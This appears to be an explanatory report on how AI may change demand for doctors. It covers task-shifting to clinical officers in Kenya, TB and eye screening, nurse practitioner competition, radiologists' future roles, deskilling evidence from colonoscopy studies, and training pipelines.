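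There is little spare money to do both. *Burnham and Healey extinguish NHS funding hopes* (Lister, 2026), an article on a campaigning news site that cites *The Times*, reports that a joint letter from the prime minister and the chancellor offered the NHS little relief from its funding problems. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) finds that NHS performance has stabilised under Labour, but that the government is unlikely to meet any of its goals because of its competing demands. Smyth was more optimistic in *Minister Smyth speech at the NHS Alliance Autumn Conference* (2026), saying that waiting lists were more than 200,000 lower than two years earlier, despite rising demand.

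The Health Foundation recommends regular reviews of the plan instead of a single fixed projection, because nobody knows which roles AI will change over the next decade. Reviews could correct a mistake about scribes or outsourcing within a year or two, but a mistake about training would take much longer, because radiology training now takes an average of 5.8 years after medical school and the first years of hospital work.

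## Nurses and clinical officers using AI where doctors are few

England's planners hope AI will let the staff they already have treat more patients. Much of Africa and Asia has far fewer doctors, and the person using AI there is often a nurse, a technician or a clinical officer. Clinical officers deliver most of Kenya's primary care. They study for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Health planners use the term "task-shifting" for moving work from doctors to staff like these.

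The World Health Organization (WHO) expects the world to be 11 million health workers short in 2030, according to *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*. In 2022 it expected a shortage of 10 million, but progress has slowed since. The shortage includes nurses and midwives as well as doctors, and equals about 16% of the world's current 70 million health workers. Kenya, India, Bangladesh and Thailand each have roughly one doctor per 1,000 people or fewer, compared with 3.4 in Britain. Kenya's rate is the lowest of the four.

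David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2024 that AI could help a wider group of workers make some of the high-stakes decisions now reserved for doctors. He described this as a possibility, not a forecast.

### How task-shifting changes doctors' hours

The effect on doctors depends on whom the other staff treat. In an invented example, the doctors in a district see 20,000 patients a year for 15 minutes each, which takes 5,000 hours. Clinical officers with AI then start treating patients too. They refer one patient in ten to a doctor for a half-hour visit, and a doctor spends two minutes checking the notes of every patient the officers see. Each of the officers' patients therefore takes five minutes of a doctor's time on average.

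| What the clinical officers do | Doctors' other visits (hours) | Checking and referrals (hours) | Total doctor-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Take over 10,000 of the doctors' visits | 2,500 | 833 | 3,333 |
| The same, and doctors use the free time for 3,333 harder cases | 4,167 | 833 | 5,000 |
| Treat 40,000 people who had no care | 5,000 | 3,333 | 8,333 |
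| Take over 10,000 visits and treat 40,000 new people | 2,500 | 4,167 | 6,667 |

The same staff with the same software could cut the need for doctors by a third or raise it by two-thirds, depending on how many visits they take over from doctors and how many new people they treat. On these assumptions, doctors' hours stay the same when the officers treat two new people for every visit they take over.

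The need for 8,333 hours of doctors' time may never become demand for more doctors. If the district has no money to hire them, the referred patients will wait for a doctor or not see one, and the number of doctors will not change.

### Clinical officers in Nairobi

The largest test of a language model in this kind of care took place at Penda Health, which runs clinics in mostly low- and middle-income neighbourhoods of Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool tested, AI Consult, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and runs in the background while a clinical officer fills in the patient's record. Each time the officer finishes a part, such as the history or the diagnosis, the model checks it and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer may open. Red brings up a warning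 that the officer must acknowledge but can still ignore.

Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics from the end of January to mid-April 2025. The comparison covers nearly 40,000 visits to 106 officers. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had AI. After a one-month running-in period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Based on the study's other figures, the raters found a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and something seriously wrong with the treatment in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

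OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and helped analyse the results, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately. These are reasons to be cautious about the exact size of the gain, but these problems are unlikely to explain all of it, because the raters did not know which group a record came from.

Officers spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each patient with the AI tool and 13.0 minutes without it, an increase of 26%. Most of the extra time went on visits where the tool ran many checks, so the officers were probably using it to fix problems. If all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year took an extra 3.4 minutes, the total would be about 22,800 hours, the work of 11 full-time officers at an organization that has a little over 100. The actual loss of staff time may be smaller, because the typical officer with AI saw only 8% fewer patients during the study than the typical officer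 without it (395 against 428).

In Nairobi, AI raised the quality of care but probably lowered the number of patients each clinical officer could see. A clinic with a queue would have to decide whether better care is worth longer waits.

Korom and colleagues do not report how the tool affected doctors' workload, which could have risen or fallen. Officers who make fewer mistakes might send fewer patients to hospital with complications, but they might also notice more illnesses that need a doctor. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, gave an example of the latter in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until the tool prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a murmur. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Without the tool, the boy would have gone home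 and not seen the specialist, at least for a while.

Better prescribing might also increase the number of visits. Patients who received a drug that the raters considered inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate drugs (12.3%), apparently because some people who leave without an antibiotic look for one elsewhere.

### The randomised trial of patients' health

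Korom and colleagues could not tell whether patients in the AI group recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered.

A later randomised trial at Penda, published in *Nature Medicine* in the summer of 2026, covered nearly 10,000 patient visits in 16 clinics. Ranji cites this trial as a warning against judging care by the steps clinicians take. Six Kenyan family doctors judged that officers with AI Consult made better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to NPR. Treatment failures, such as deaths and symptoms that did not clear up, were 23% less common with AI, but there were too few to rule out chance. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the health charity that sponsored the trial, says a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful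 difference.

Ranji's reading is fair, but the result is equally consistent with a worthwhile benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic would get better anyway, so even very good advice can prevent only a few failures.

AI Consult cost four cents per patient in the trial, which would come to about $16,000 a year at Penda, so the officers' time matters much more than the software's price. The trial did not examine whether AI helped the clinics treat more people. Jonathan Chen, a doctor and data scientist at Stanford who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that future versions could draft the notes or talk to patients directly, which might free officers to see more patients. The current version only checks the officer's work, which adds a step to the visit.

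Clinics with paper records, or with nobody to coach staff, would probably benefit less at first than Penda did. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017 and had already used simpler reminder software, which, along with other improvements, helped raise its adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. Its managers also coached officers to respond to the AI tool's warnings. In the first month, before that coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been chance.

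The officers may also need less help over time. The tool's first check raised a red warning in 45% of the AI group's visits at the start of the study and 35% by the end. The rate stayed at 45% to 50% among officers who could not see the warnings. Njeri compares the tool to a superior telling her where she could do better. In a clinic without a senior doctor, the tool provides some supervision that nobody was giving, so it does not replace a doctor's work.

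### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

A chest X-ray can show the lung damage that tuberculosis usually causes, but many clinics in the worst-affected countries have an X-ray machine and no radiologist. Since 2021 WHO has recommended that tuberculosis screening programmes may use software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 or over. The software gives each X-ray a score, and a health worker sends anyone who scores above a chosen threshold for a laboratory sputum test.

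A programme that screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, might set the threshold so that its AI software flags 90 of those 100 and 30% of everyone else. That would send 3,060 people for a sputum test, and only one in 34 would have the disease. Technicians do the tests, and nurses or community health workers usually hand out the six months of drugs. Doctors would be needed mainly for the complicated cases among the 90.

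A radiologist who took a minute over each X-ray would have spent 167 hours on the 10,000, less than a tenth of a year's work. Where there was no radiologist, the software saves none of that time, because the X-rays would have gone unread or the clinic would not have taken them. In a randomised trial in Malawi, published in 2021, MacPherson and colleagues compared usual care with this kind of screening plus HIV testing in nearly 1,500 adults with a cough. The screened group started tuberculosis treatment sooner. The trial studied delays in treatment and did not settle how screening affects doctors' hours.

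Tuberculosis software has little effect on the number of radiologists employed in countries with few doctors. It could affect how many they train later, because a health ministry that already has a cheap way to read chest X-rays has less reason to pay for radiologists to do it.

### Eye screening in India, Thailand and Bangladesh

At dozens of satellite clinics run by Aravind Eye Hospital in Madurai, in southern India, technicians photograph patients' eyes and software gives a preliminary diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Doctors at the main hospital review the diagnosis and sign off within an hour, according to Hall (2025), in *Doc in the Machine*. The ophthalmologist Grayson Armstrong, who visited in 2024, told Hall that Aravind had treated over a million patients by telemedicine the year before and that most could stay with their local clinic.

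The AI only assists specialists here, but it lets each one cover many more patients. If an expert took one minute to check each case, a million cases would take 16,700 hours, or about a year's work for eight full-time doctors. Ten-minute examinations in person would require more than 80. Sending photographs to a specialist would save much of this time even without AI. India would not have hired the other 70 or so doctors anyway, since most of the people at risk live far from any ophthalmologist.

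In Boston, where Armstrong works, similar cameras have taken some work away from eye doctors. When primary care clinics there began using them, 20% to 30% of patients with diabetes had a positive result. The others did not need an eye appointment, though some would otherwise have gone to a specialist. In a Tamil Nadu village, such a camera mostly finds patients who would not otherwise have seen an eye doctor.

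In a 2020 study, Beede and colleagues, mostly from Google, watched nurses in 11 Thai clinics use the company's eye-screening software. The software rejected about a fifth of some 1,800 photographs for poor quality. Many clinics had no darkened room, and slow internet delayed the results. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy.

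Rejected photographs can use up the specialist time that screening is supposed to save. If 10% of patients with clear photographs test positive, 1,000 patients produce 100 referrals when every photograph is usable. If the software rejects the photographs of one patient in five and all those patients are referred, there are 280 referrals, 200 of them because of bad photographs. The nurse also loses time repeating photographs and explaining to patients why they need to travel. Better cameras, a curtain over the window or software that tolerates poorer images would reduce the number of referrals.

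The only direct measurement of specialists' output comes from Bangladesh, where specialists in the eye-clinic trial described earlier completed 39% more visits per hour on days with AI. This figure doesn't show whether the clinic went on to treat more people or hire fewer specialists. With so few eye specialists, the country has plenty of untreated disease to fill the time saved, provided that patients can reach the clinic and pay.

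### Nurse practitioners in richer countries

In the United States, most people who see a nurse practitioner could have seen a doctor, so task-shifting is more likely to take work from doctors there than in places where doctors are few. Nurse practitioners earn a median of about $130,000 a year, according to Invezz's *As AI wipes out entry-level jobs, one sector is booming* (2025), which is far less than most doctors. If AI narrowed the skill gap, employers would have more reason to hire nurse practitioners instead. But the savings also depend on how many patients each sees. If a family doctor costs twice as much but sees twice as many patients an hour, the clinic saves nothing by hiring a nurse practitioner.

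Autor and Thompson's theory in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) is that automation's effect on pay depends more on which of a job's tasks machines take over than on how many. If machines take the simple tasks, fewer people qualify for the harder work that remains, and those who do earn more. Pay tends to fall when machines take the hardest tasks, because more people qualify, though employment may grow.

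Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of American clerk whose work computers partly automated over about four decades. Accounting clerks lost filing and basic arithmetic but kept the difficult problems, and their pay rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations but kept the counting and stocking, and their pay fell by 13% while their numbers rose by 175%. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required went with an 18% rise in pay. Autor and Thompson measured expertise indirectly, by how specialised the words in a job's description were.

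AI scribes remove doctors' clerical work and leave the medicine, much as accounting software did for clerks. A model that diagnoses as well as a specialist is more like an inventory scanner, because it takes over the expert part of the job. An easier job wouldn't let more people become doctors, because the law requires a degree and a licence. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, the extra workers would be nurse practitioners and physician associates, and doctors would compete with them for the same patients.

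Earlier changes in the law provide some evidence of that competition. Many American states have gradually let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision, and a 2016 study by Kleiner and colleagues compared states with different rules. Where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, doctors earned more and worked longer hours, while nurse practitioners earned less and worked shorter hours. Routine child check-ups also cost more. Doctors' pay and hours therefore respond when nurses can do the same work, although states that restrict nurses may differ in other ways.

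The number of doctors has grown despite that competition. The United States had 981,000 physicians in 2022, 127% more than in 1980, while the number of nurses of all kinds rose by 143% to 4.1 million, according to the Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago. Americans spent far more on health care over those decades, which allowed both numbers to grow. The totals cannot show how many doctors there would have been with fewer nurses, and most nurses do not do doctors' work.

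In an American survey of 327 health facility managers, 97% of hospitals planned to keep or increase their nurse practitioners, physician associates and similar staff in 2026, according to Shryock (2026), in *97% of hospitals are locking in APP staffing for good*. Medical Economics notes that the survey did not ask doctors how this affects their patient lists, their measured productivity or the time they spend supervising. CHG, the company behind the survey, makes money by placing such staff in temporary jobs.

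Some of the saving could be lost to supervision. In the AAMC's "high use" scenario, each additional nurse practitioner in primary care reduces the need for doctors by 0.5. If AI let nurse practitioners handle harder cases with less supervision and the figure rose to 0.7, 100,000 additional nurse practitioners would reduce the need by 70,000 doctors instead of 50,000. The extra 20,000 is more than half of the estimated American shortfall. No trial has measured whether AI changes this ratio. The small effect of adding pharmacists and other staff to English GP surgeries suggests the ratio might not change much.

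### What economists expected in 2026

Economists mostly expect health care to keep adding jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists ranked health professionals among the occupations they expected to grow most by 2030, even if AI advances rapidly, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Across the economy, they thought rapid progress could push about 10 million Americans out of the labour force by 2050.

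"Health professionals" includes nurses, pharmacists and therapists. The forecast could come true even if nurse practitioners took most of the new jobs and the number of doctors stayed flat. It also ends in 2030, before a medical student who started in 2026 would finish residency.

A survey of economists that Becker's Hospital Review reported in June 2026 is weaker evidence about doctors. It probably came from The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026), which appeared at the same time and covers the same topic. The newspaper asked 16 prominent economists, including Daron Acemoglu and Autor, for their views and predictions. Furman (2026), a Harvard economist, describes its subject as whether AI will improve workers' lives or take their jobs. The newspaper picked the panel to discuss work in general, and did not survey a representative sample or people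 who employ doctors.

### When task-shifting replaces future doctors

AI has most clearly enlarged the medical workforce where patients had no doctor to begin with, such as villagers in Tamil Nadu or people with a cough at a clinic without a radiologist. At Penda, clinical officers were already doing the work before AI was introduced. No one has reported a doctor losing a job to the software in any of these places.

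If nurses and clinical officers using AI replace doctors, it would happen through cuts to medical school places. A health ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between training doctors and training cheaper staff, and AI makes the cheaper staff more useful. Suppose a ministry can train three clinical officers for the price of one doctor. If it gives up 200 places for doctors each year, it can train 600 more clinical officers. After 20 years, ignoring retirements, the country would have 12,000 more clinical officers and 4,000 fewer doctors than otherwise.

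Those officers would also create work for doctors. If each saw 5,000 patients a year and each patient used five minutes of a doctor's time, as in the earlier example, the country would need 2,500 more doctors to take referrals and check notes, after giving up 4,000. If software did the checking and doctors only took referrals, it would need 1,500. The country would still provide 60 million more visits a year, which may well be worth more to its people than 4,000 doctors, but patients who needed surgery or a specialist would wait longer.

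A ministry that wanted to avoid this could train more doctors as well as more clinical officers, or tie the number of new officers to the number of doctors available to take referrals. Either would cost more. Many poor countries also lack the money to employ all the doctors they train, so cutting medical school places there may reduce the number of employed doctors less than expected.

In richer countries, the choice is harder to see because different bodies make it. In the United States, Congress limits how many residency places Medicare pays for, states decide what nurse practitioners may do alone, and hospitals decide whom to hire. If AI-assisted nurse practitioners shorten the wait for a family doctor, Congress will be under less pressure to pay for more residencies. The country would then train fewer doctors than it otherwise would, even though no one decided to replace them.

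## How doctors' training and division of work may change

A country could keep the same number of doctors while their daily work, pay and training all changed. Radiologists have described these possible changes in the most detail. Jan Beger, who has worked in imaging technology for more than 20 years, and the radiologists Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten each wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035, using the same template and without consulting one another. All three expect AI to handle most routine scans while radiologists remain accountable for the results, but they disagree about how many radiologists there will be and how good their jobs will be.

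### Three job descriptions for 2035

Korchi expects the radiology profession to grow, with radiologists using AI to learn more from each scan and handle more scans, while spending more time with patients and other specialists. Beger expects each radiologist to produce more, so that hospitals employ fewer and give those who remain the ambiguous, rare and dangerous cases. Agten expects the profession to split into a few specialists who settle difficult cases and supervise the software, proceduralists who do ultrasound and guide needles, and a large group of checkers who review AI reports remotely for little more than a trainee's pay.

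| | Korchi | Beger | Agten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of radiologists | Grows with demand for scans | Falls | Falls, though perhaps not by much |
| Pay and security | Good across the profession | Good for those who keep a job | High for specialists, poor for checkers |
| Who answers for AI's reports | Radiologists, with full authority | The radiologist who signs | Specialists have full authority, checkers only sign off |

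The numbers of scans and radiologists in the United States have both increased, which fits Korchi's forecast so far. But American radiologists have made little use of AI, and his forecast depends on scans continuing to grow faster than AI saves time. The Swedish and British breast-screening studies support Beger's premise that each radiologist can do more. As Beger and colleagues acknowledge, those studies don't show whether hospitals will use the time saved to cut posts or to treat more patients. The closest real example of Beger's forecast is iKang, which cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 and raised the basic pay of those it kept.

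Agten's prediction of a large, badly paid group of checkers has the least direct evidence, because no health system yet lets AI report scans alone on the scale he describes. Its logic also has a gap. Suppose 60 radiologists in a region read routine scans, and checking an AI report takes a third as long as reading the scan. The region then needs only 20 checkers. Competition from the other 40 pushes pay down, but the group of checkers is small. If the number of scans tripled, all 60 would have work and there would be little reason for their pay to fall. The group is likely to be both large and badly paid only if training programmes keep producing too many radiologists, or if the law lets people with less training do the checking.

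A rule requiring a radiologist to sign off AI reports would more likely help to create the checkers Agten forecasts, since somebody would have to sign. Readers who commented online objected that European law has such a rule and that it would prevent his forecast from coming true.

Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging AI, and his forecast that fewer radiologists will produce more would also appeal to the hospital managers who buy such products. Korchi owns shares in GE HealthCare and several imaging-AI companies and advises some of them. Agten, whose forecast is the bleakest, declares no conflicts of interest.

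### Who gains when doctors produce more

Radiologists who produce more with AI may not be paid more. *AI productivity will not benefit employed radiologists* (2025), an opinion article in the *European Journal of Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that employers, investors and software vendors will take most of the gain. It relies on the economist James Bessen's history of American weaving. A weaver in 1900 could make 50 times as much cloth as one in 1800, but cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and the number of weaving jobs quadrupled. After 1920 people had enough cloth, so demand stopped growing. Output per weaver kept rising by about 3% a year, and employers cut jobs. At that rate, a quarter of the jobs disappear in ten years.

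In Bessen's other example, the number of graphic designers more than quadrupled between 1979 and 2007 as software replaced hot-metal typesetting, but their median pay stagnated. The number of doctors could likewise grow without their pay rising to reflect their extra output.

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist reads 50 scans a day at $50 each, which brings in $2,500. Software costing $2 a scan lets her read 60, which brings in $3,000. After paying for the software, that leaves $2,880, a gain of $380 a day.

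- If she is a partner in the practice, she shares the $380. If she is on a salary, her employer keeps it unless she can negotiate a raise.
- If the vendor raises its price to $8 a scan, the gain falls to $20.
- If insurers cut the fee by an eighth, the gain falls to $5.
- If the practice has no extra scans to read, five radiologists can do the work of six, and the practice saves a salary.

Radiologists therefore gain only if fees hold up, vendors compete on price, there are enough scans, and the radiologists either own the practice or can easily find another job. Finding another job is easy in the United States today, where employers have many vacancies and pay is rising. But the share of American practices that radiologists own fell from 63% in 2012 to 46% in 2024, while private equity's share rose from 1% to 13%.

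The article argues that scarcity does not protect radiologists, because scarce, expensive workers are the most profitable to automate. That is true over a decade, but scarcity gives radiologists bargaining power until software can replace them. The article also overstates how close that replacement is. It takes the 44% cut in readings in Sweden to mean that one radiologist with AI can do the work of two, but this applies only to reading mammograms that two people used to read.

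### Losing a skill

Doctors who rely on software may also become worse at working without it. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, distinguish three risks. Deskilling means losing an ability a doctor already has, never-skilling means never acquiring it, and mis-skilling means learning it wrongly because of the software's mistakes.

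The most-cited evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. A randomised trial at the centres then determined which days the software was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, or precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

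Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to depend on the software and paid less attention when it was off. Reduced attention is a more plausible explanation than lost skill, because doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to spot a polyp in three months.

Other things changed at the same time, however. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been hurrying, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Even on days when they used AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any software. Different patients or busier doctors would explain a fall on days both with and without AI. The effect remained after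 the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for haste.

The drop was also largest at the two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand. If those rates were unusually high by chance over the three months, they would tend to fall in the next three anyway. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about six per 100 colonoscopies, so most of the adenomas they missed were probably the less dangerous kind.

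Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian study published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

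| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did no better or worse after AI than before it. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, five found more, and two hardly changed. But the study was too small to rule out a sizeable loss, such as a fall from 28.3% to about 23% for the experienced doctors, which would be almost as large as the one in Poland.

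The two studies also differ because the Polish doctors were using AI on some days and not others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If both results are right, doctors pay less attention while they expect the software's help and recover once they stop using it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre with software in half of its examination rooms, a set-up closer to the Polish one. Detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years, though doctors' growing experience could have hidden a small loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the evidence on lost skills, found only the Polish study, and classed it as an early signal. The Norwegian and Japanese results weaken that signal.

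Deskilling harms patients only when the software is off or wrong. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at American veterans' hospitals with polyp software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without it. A patient at a hospital that always uses the software might never notice that the doctor had become worse without it. The loss of skill matters more when the doctor's job is to catch the software's errors, which is why Emanuel and Khosla count deskilling as a reason for AI to work alone. The results of the colonoscopy studies are too mixed to give that argument much support.

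Preserving skills would take doctors' time. If software cuts a department's reading time by 20%, turning it off one day in five to keep doctors in practice would reduce the saving to 16%.

### Never learning, and learning wrongly

Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced doctors, because they learn by handling many ordinary cases. Suppose a hospital's trainees each read 4,000 X-rays a year. If software clears 40% of them, each trainee reads only 2,400 a year and needs 20 months to read as many as they used to in 12. The hospital could lengthen training, or it could have trainees read some of the cleared X-rays, which would reduce the time the software saves.

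There is little evidence that this harms trainees. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, discusses a *Nature Medicine* article that raises the concern, and notes that direct causal evidence is lacking. The effect may depend on the tool. Software that gives a diagnosis lets students skip the reasoning, while software that asks them questions and comments on their answers may strengthen it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did not get worse after using AI, which offers some reassurance, but each had already learned the basics by doing at least 100 colonoscopies without it. An editorial on the veterans' study warned that the software could be a crutch for trainees, hiding a lack of skill until it is taken away.

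Mis-skilling happens only when the software is wrong and the learner believes it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than hospital software would get wrong, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in real clinics. In another experiment, doctors followed bad advice about as readily whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. Trainees can learn mistakes from a senior doctor too, but trainees in hundreds of hospitals could learn the same mistake from one faulty program.

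Teaching material written by AI has similar problems. Experts judged 56% of GPT-4's summaries of 184 diseases good enough for teaching and 16% inadequate. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones probably do better.

None of these experiments followed trainees long enough to show whether they kept making the mistakes. Until longer studies are done, a training programme that removes routine reading takes a risk of unknown size.

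### Ten years to train a specialist

An American who started medical school in autumn 2026 and chose radiology would finish training in 2035 or 2036. People choosing their careers now therefore have to guess which of the three job descriptions is right.

Planners have the same problem. Suppose a country has 40,000 radiologists, trains 1,200 a year, and cuts its intake by a quarter from 2027 because it expects AI to save time. Training takes six years, so the first smaller group finishes in 2033. If planners realise in 2032 that AI is saving less time than expected and restore the places, five smaller groups are already in training. The gap grows until 2037, five years after the correction, when the country has 1,500 fewer radiologists than it would have had, nearly 4% of the total. Closing it would require training more than 1,200 a year for a while, and hospitals would need enough senior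 radiologists to teach them.

Training too many radiologists is also slow to correct. If the country keeps training 1,200 a year and AI halves the work, new radiologists will compete for too few jobs, and cutting the intake will not reduce the number finishing for another six years. An oversupply wastes public money and years of young doctors' lives, while a shortage leaves patients waiting. Planners who think a shortage and an oversupply are equally likely have reason to cut places slowly, especially as unmet demand can absorb some of the surplus. Beger and colleagues advise planning for a range of outcomes and teaching skills that are useful in all three futures they describe, chiefly procedures and deep knowledge of one area.

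Students can also cause a shortage by avoiding a specialty. In a 2018 survey, 44% of American medical students said that AI made radiology less appealing, according to the article on productivity. Yet applications for radiology training reached a nine-year high in 2019. The early-2020 survey of medical students described earlier also found that AI put people off. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, and students' answers have been a poor guide to what they do. American applications have fallen since 2023, but they would have to fall by another 37% from their 2026 level before there were fewer applicants than places, though programmes would have less choice well before that.

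Medical students who avoid radiology because of AI may not end up in a specialty where their jobs are safer. If AI starts to handle consultations without a doctor, family doctors and endocrinologists could lose more work than radiologists who do biopsies.

### The duties doctors want to keep

Doctors' own organisations have tried to say which parts of the job should stay with doctors. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), published in August with the Digital Medicine Society, lists five lasting responsibilities:

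- keeping patients' trust through human connection;
- exercising clinical judgment and answering for it;
- leading changes in medical practice, including which work can go to other staff, patients or technology;
- overseeing the safe use of technology;
- training future doctors and preserving expertise that does not depend on AI.

The AMA writes that its aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today." Payerchin (2026), in *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace*, compares the AMA's list of those responsibilities with five tasks from an essay by Emanuel and Khosla. The essay says AI already rivals doctors at these tasks, which include taking a history and choosing tests. The two lists hardly overlap, so a clinic could give most of the essay's tasks to software and still satisfy most of the AMA's list. They conflict over judgment, because both include choosing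 a treatment.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that doctors should make that decision. Barney (2026), in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, reports their argument that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that someone has to answer for the choice. They describe the doctor's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty," and think doctors own that risk only if they still reason about the decision. By that standard, Agten's checkers, who would sign reports at high volume, could not really be accountable for them.

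However, patients may not want a doctor for each of these duties. Someone who needs more blood pressure tablets may prefer a chatbot at midnight to an appointment next week, and a woman with a normal mammogram may not care who read it. A company can also accept at least financial liability for mistakes, as the maker of the diabetic eye software already promises to do. Parsons and Rodman's best point is that a doctor who expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently. That applies to a family doctor treating someone's heart failure for years, but much less to an urgent care doctor treating a sore throat.

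The number of doctors needed depends on how often patients insist on seeing one. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 half-hour visits a year, which take 5,000 doctor-hours. If AI handles the visits of everyone who does not ask for a doctor, and the remaining visits last 45 minutes, doctors work 3,750 hours when half of the patients ask for one and 1,500 when a fifth do. The AMA's list would be intact in both cases. Patients might ask less often if insurers charged them more to see a doctor.

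The AMA's position has become more conditional. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in August that doctors "have to be in the loop." In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. This implies that some software could earn it. In an August discussion paper, the FDA considered assessing generative AI devices in much the same way as doctors are assessed. If regulators adopted that approach, software could qualify for some of a doctor's work by passing similar tests, and patients and insurers would have more say over which visits still needed a person.
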